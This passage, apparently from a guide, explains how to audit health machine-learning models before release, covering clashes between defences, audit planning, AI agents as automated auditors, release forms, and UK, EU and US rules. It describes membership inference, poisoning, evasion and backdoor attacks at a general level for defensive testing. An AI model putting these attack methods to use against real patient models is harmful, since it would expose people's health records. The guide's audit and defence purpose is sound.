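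## What should be tested before a health model is released?

A health service should test the complete system it plans to release, with every defence switched on and the same outputs its users will see. Testing each defence alone isn't enough, because a defence against one attack can make another attack easier. For example, training a model to resist false inputs can make it easier to tell whose records it learned from.

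### When defences interfere

*Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviews the research on these side effects. It traces most of them to how much better a model does on its training data than on new data, and to how much the model depends on single records. Defences change both, and many attacks exploit them.

| Defence | Main purpose | What it can make worse |
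|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resist altered inputs | Membership inference, copying of the model, accuracy gaps between groups |
| Removing outliers | Resist poisoning | Membership and attribute inference against the people who remain, bias against minorities |
| Differential privacy | Hide membership | Evasion, accuracy gaps between groups |
| Training for equal treatment | Reduce discrimination | Membership inference, evasion, poisoning |
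| Explaining each score | Expose bias | Evasion, poisoning, copying and inference |

Adversarial training can give some records more influence over the model's answers. More training data weakens this effect, and a larger model strengthens it. If a service removes outliers from its data, the retrained model memorises the next most unusual patients, so the service has to repeat any privacy test it ran before the removal.

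Private training can also mislead a tester by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, so that a gradient attack fails even though a search that uses only the model's scores would succeed. However, one study in the review found that private training with certain settings did make models more robust.

In the worked example, explaining a score can reveal information about both the resident and the model. Anyone who opens a letter that lists smoking among the reasons for a high score learns that the resident smokes. If the letter adds that smoking contributed 1.0 to the logit, it also reveals one of the model's five numbers.

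In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the central server, so the server can't take the median of the updates. Without extra cryptography, a health service must choose between hiding each update and checking it for poisoning.

Adversarial training can have helpful side effects. In the example, training against false smoking answers pushed the smoking weight to zero, so the score can't reveal whether someone smokes.

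The evidence has large gaps. Duddu and colleagues listed 14 pairings of a defence and a risk that nobody had explored, and *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing such combinations, says a comprehensive evaluation is still missing. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that, among several general privacy defences, those that leaked less were also less resistant to altered inputs.

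There is little evidence so far from health data on whether adversarial training makes a model leak more about its training records. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested models with membership attacks, which try to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. A score of 1 meant the attack did no better than guessing. An undefended logistic regression scored 0.991 on breast cancer records and 0.965 on intensive-care records, while an adversarially trained XGBoost model scored 0.983 and 1.000. These scores show no sign of extra leakage, but the two models also differ in type, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Mohammadi and colleagues note that studies of differentially private medical models rarely test their defences at several values of ε, the privacy budget, so it is hard to tell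 how privacy and resistance to attack trade off.

### Planning an audit

An audit starts with the threat model, because there are far more possible attacks than anyone can test. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a way to choose among them. The owner answers a questionnaire about the system with one kind of attacker in mind, such as an employee or a customer. Software then matches each known attack to the access it needs and the damage it could do, looks up success rates from earlier studies, and ranks the risks.

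The ranking is a reasonable first draft, but it inherits the assumptions of those studies, many of which gave attackers more access than a resident or a clerk would have. For the call-list classifier, the plan might look like this:

| Attack to run | Attacker | Baseline | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers and missing visits | A resident, then the data contractor | Random valid changes of the same size | Share of people who cross the threshold after one change and after two |
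| Planted training records | One dishonest clinic | The same model trained on clean data | Change in scores for the smallest groups, and whether the service's checks caught the records |
| Membership inference | Someone with a person's full record and one score | The share of candidates known to be in the data | People identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and weighted precision |
| Attribute inference | A relative who knows the other fields | The best guess without the model | Accuracy for the most exposed people, inside and outside the training data |

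Auditors use the baselines to avoid counting against the model anything it didn't cause, such as a guess about smoking that a relative could have made without the score.

The tester should also attack the model as someone who knows its defences would. If the service rejects any BMI above 60, the tester should only try values of 60 or less. If the service rounds its scores, the tester should work from the rounded scores.

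An attack's average success rate can hide which people are most at risk. If an attack succeeds against 20 of 1,000 residents, the average rate is 2%. But if 15 of those 20 belong to a group of 50, the rate is 30% in that group and about 0.5% for everyone else. The report therefore needs results for each group and for the most exposed individuals in each group.

Before it sees any test results, the service should write down which results would block the release. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) recommends that whoever runs the test be independent of whoever decides on the release. A model that fails might still be safe to offer in a more restricted form, or the service might change it and test it again. Each audit covers only one version of a model, so a retrained model needs a new audit.

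### How much a clean result proves

A failed attack can mean the model is safe or the attack was weak. Brännvall and colleagues argue that testers should treat an attack like a laboratory instrument and report the smallest leak it could have detected, whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate leakage, and how uncertain the estimate is.

Suppose a privacy test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Run on 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance even if the model leaks nothing. A cautious tester might therefore require four flags before concluding that the model leaks, since chance alone produces that many only about 2% of the time. If the model completely exposes three people, the test flags all three, but it reaches four only if there is also at least one false alarm, which happens in 63% of cases. The model would therefore pass more than one time in three.

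A tester can find out what a test attack detects by running it on a model with a known leak. For example, the tester can insert artificial records into the training data and see whether the attack finds them. The inserted records should resemble the patients most at risk, because a test on typical patients makes the model look safer than it is.

Proving that a particular patient is safe is harder still. If an attack fails against all 100 models trained on a patient's record, its true success rate against that patient could still be as high as 3%. A service with only one model to test has much weaker evidence.

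### AI agents as auditors

Many health services have nobody who can run these attacks. A July 2026 study by Eniolade tested whether AI agents could run them. Each agent received a trained model, a patient dataset and a written specification, and had to write and run its own code within 40 tool calls. The specification required a one-step gradient attack, a membership attack with four reference models, a search for the decision boundary, and a check of whether predicted risks matched real outcomes.

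The task had six variants, which combined two datasets with three types of model. Each of three AI models attempted every variant three times, for 54 runs in all.

| AI model | Fully correct runs | Average turns per run | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

GPT-4o stopped without writing a report in five runs, submitted an empty file in another, and combined four correct results into the wrong total in another. These failures had little to do with the attacks. Claude took about 25 minutes to work through all six variants.

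The agents' instructions included pseudocode for every test, so these results show that the agents can follow instructions, but not that they can work out which attacks matter for a new system. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were more than a year old when Eniolade ran the tests, and stronger models have come out since, so the completion rates probably understate what agents can do now.

The audit is weaker than the agents' performance. It combines the four results into a score out of 100, using weights that Eniolade set out in a separate preprint and that nobody else has validated. Resistance to membership inference counts for 25 points, so a model that revealed every member of its training data could still score 75 and be rated "conditional" instead of "not recommended".

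The membership test also reports average accuracy, on at most 200 members and 200 outsiders. With 200 outsiders, one false alarm is a false positive rate of 0.5%, so the test can't measure the very low rates at which an attacker could be confident that someone is a member.

The hardened XGBoost models got a perfect score against altered inputs. However, XGBoost has no gradient, so the attack used directions from a logistic regression instead. Eniolade acknowledges that the perfect score could mean either that the defence worked or that those directions were useless against XGBoost. An audit should include an attack that doesn't need a gradient, such as the genetic search that Djilani and colleagues used against XGBoost. It should also cover poisoning and model copying, which Eniolade's audit leaves out.

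Attacks are as cheap as audits because both use the same code. A Claude run cost about 67 cents, so lack of expertise no longer protects a model. Outsiders still lack access, though. The agents had the model file and labelled patient data, while a resident who knows only whether a coach phoned has neither. If the service publishes its model for download and similar records are available elsewhere, an attacker can start from nearly the same position as the auditor.

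### Three ways to release a model

How much access outsiders get depends on the form of release.

| Form of release | What an outsider can do | What the service can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Run unlimited queries and inspect the model's internals | Nothing about copies already made |
| Offer scores through an interface | Send the queries the service allows | Tighten limits, replace the model or shut it down |
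| Keep the model in a secure environment | See only approved results | Change access at any time |

A model whose weights are published has to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. A model that passed a membership test in 2021 might have failed against the stronger attack that Zarifzadeh and colleagues published two years later. A service could have responded if it only offered scores through an interface, but not if it had published the weights. Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing published weights against a stronger attacker than the service expects. This leaves a margin for attackers with more data or computing power, but not necessarily for a better method. A differential privacy guarantee also covers future methods, if ε is small enough to give meaningful protection.

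An interface gives the service more control, but attackers can spread their queries over many accounts and keep every answer they receive. Testers should therefore assume that an attacker can make more queries than one account permits.

In a secure research environment, approved researchers work on the records inside a controlled computer system, and staff review anything taken out. This suits research better than daily use, because a useful model usually has to be moved out of the environment eventually. For example, a service that phones residents has to run its model on live records.

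### Checking models at the exit in the UK

Staff in trusted research environments have long experience of checking tables and charts, but nobody can tell by reading a neural network's weights whether they reveal information about a patient. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the environments it studied had no mature processes or tools for checking models and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

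*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes a free toolset called SACRO-ML. One part, SafeModel, warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model, and another attacks the finished model.

The Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) describes how a health data environment uses the tools. Researchers document the model's purpose and training and supply the files. Output checkers review the SACRO-ML results and decide whether to release the model, return it for changes or refuse release. HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes a similar process in Dundee, with separate reviews of the documents and the model.

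*How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, proposes starting much earlier, with a six-phase framework that runs from design to release and assigns responsibilities in each phase. Starting early makes sense because a researcher who learns only at the release stage that a random forest has memorised patient data may have wasted months.

These procedures deal with leaks. A model with a backdoor could pass them all, so a health service that receives a model still has to test it for evasion and poisoning.

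Elsewhere, checks can be lighter. Brännvall and colleagues report that Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire in which attack testing is one question among many. That may be enough for a logistic regression with five parameters and a million training records, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a large network trained on data from a few hundred people with HIV.

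### What European law asks for

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the first question is whether a trained model is itself personal data. If it is, anyone who receives it takes on legal duties. *Opinion 28/2024* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A regulator should look for evidence that nobody can extract training data from the model by reasonable means, and that the model's answers don't relate to the people whose data it was trained on.

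The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted in July 2026, suggest a test for cases where nobody can trace how an inference arises. The test compares what someone could infer about a person from two versions of the released data, one produced with that person's records and one without. If the inference works only with the first version, it relies on the person's records. Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*.

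This is the same comparison used in membership inference. It also matches Francis's position on attribute inference, because a guess that works equally well for people outside the training data doesn't count against the model. A classifier that has learned how smoking affects admissions could therefore pass, although a particular resident's score would still be personal data.

The draft requires the chance of being identified to be insignificant for every person in the data, which is a demanding standard. It doesn't explain how to show this with tests that are weakest for single individuals. Brännvall and colleagues note that it also doesn't mention differential privacy, and they know of no data protection authority that has set an acceptable value for ε, the method's privacy-loss parameter.

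Whether a model counts as personal data will matter even more under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 law on sharing health records. Researchers will work in secure environments, and a public body will review downloads so that only non-personal data leave. A model that counts as personal data would have to stay inside. Under the law as adopted, most rules on reusing records apply from March 2029.

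Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they need measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Systems that keep learning must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into their training.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The stand-alone category includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for healthcare services. A system that lists people to phone about voluntary coaching might fall outside both categories.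 The GDPR already requires appropriate security for any system that handles personal data.

### What US rules ask for

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors who handle data for them. Many public health agencies are not subject to it, although hospitals may send them patient data for public health purposes.

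HIPAA offers two ways to turn patient records into data it no longer protects. An organisation can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, or an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The rules were written for records and don't mention trained models. Removing names wouldn't stop a membership attack, because the attacker already has the target's record. The expert's assessment is the more meaningful test for a model, and an audit could supply evidence for it.

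The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model evasion and data leakage among the threats manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance isn't binding, and an agency's outreach list may not be a medical device. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that regulators rarely require tests of how well medical AI resists attack.

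### Do privacy rules help poisoners?

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law can protect an attacker. Detecting a poisoning campaign may require comparing many patients' records, often across several hospitals, which HIPAA and the GDPR can restrict. In their scenario, recruits recite scripted symptoms at visits that each look genuine, so only the pattern across visits reveals the attack.

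The rules are less of an obstacle within one hospital than this suggests. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records without patients' permission for quality improvement, auditing and fraud detection, as long as it uses no more information than it needs. The GDPR requires organisations to protect data against unauthorised changes and to test their security regularly. It also requires an additional legal justification for using health data, and any search of the data must be proportionate. But a hospital that searches its own records for 200 nearly identical accounts of chest pain has a good case under both laws. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that institutions' fear of breaking the rules is the bigger obstacle.

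Their argument is stronger when the evidence is spread across hospitals. HIPAA's permission to share records for another hospital's quality or fraud checks generally applies only if both hospitals have treated the patient, so it doesn't cover pooling the records of recruits who each visit a single hospital. The hospitals could still compare counts of suspicious phrases, or remove identifying details before pooling the records, but they might miss a subtle pattern.

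Deletion causes a more direct conflict. Privacy law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, and Brännvall and colleagues call deleting the source data good practice in secure processing. But once the training records are gone, nobody can search them for planted entries, retrain the model without a dishonest clinic's data, or repeat the comparison in the EDPB's draft. A service could keep the records in restricted storage while the model is in use and document that they are needed for security and repeat testing, but it would then have to protect that archive from ordinary hackers too.
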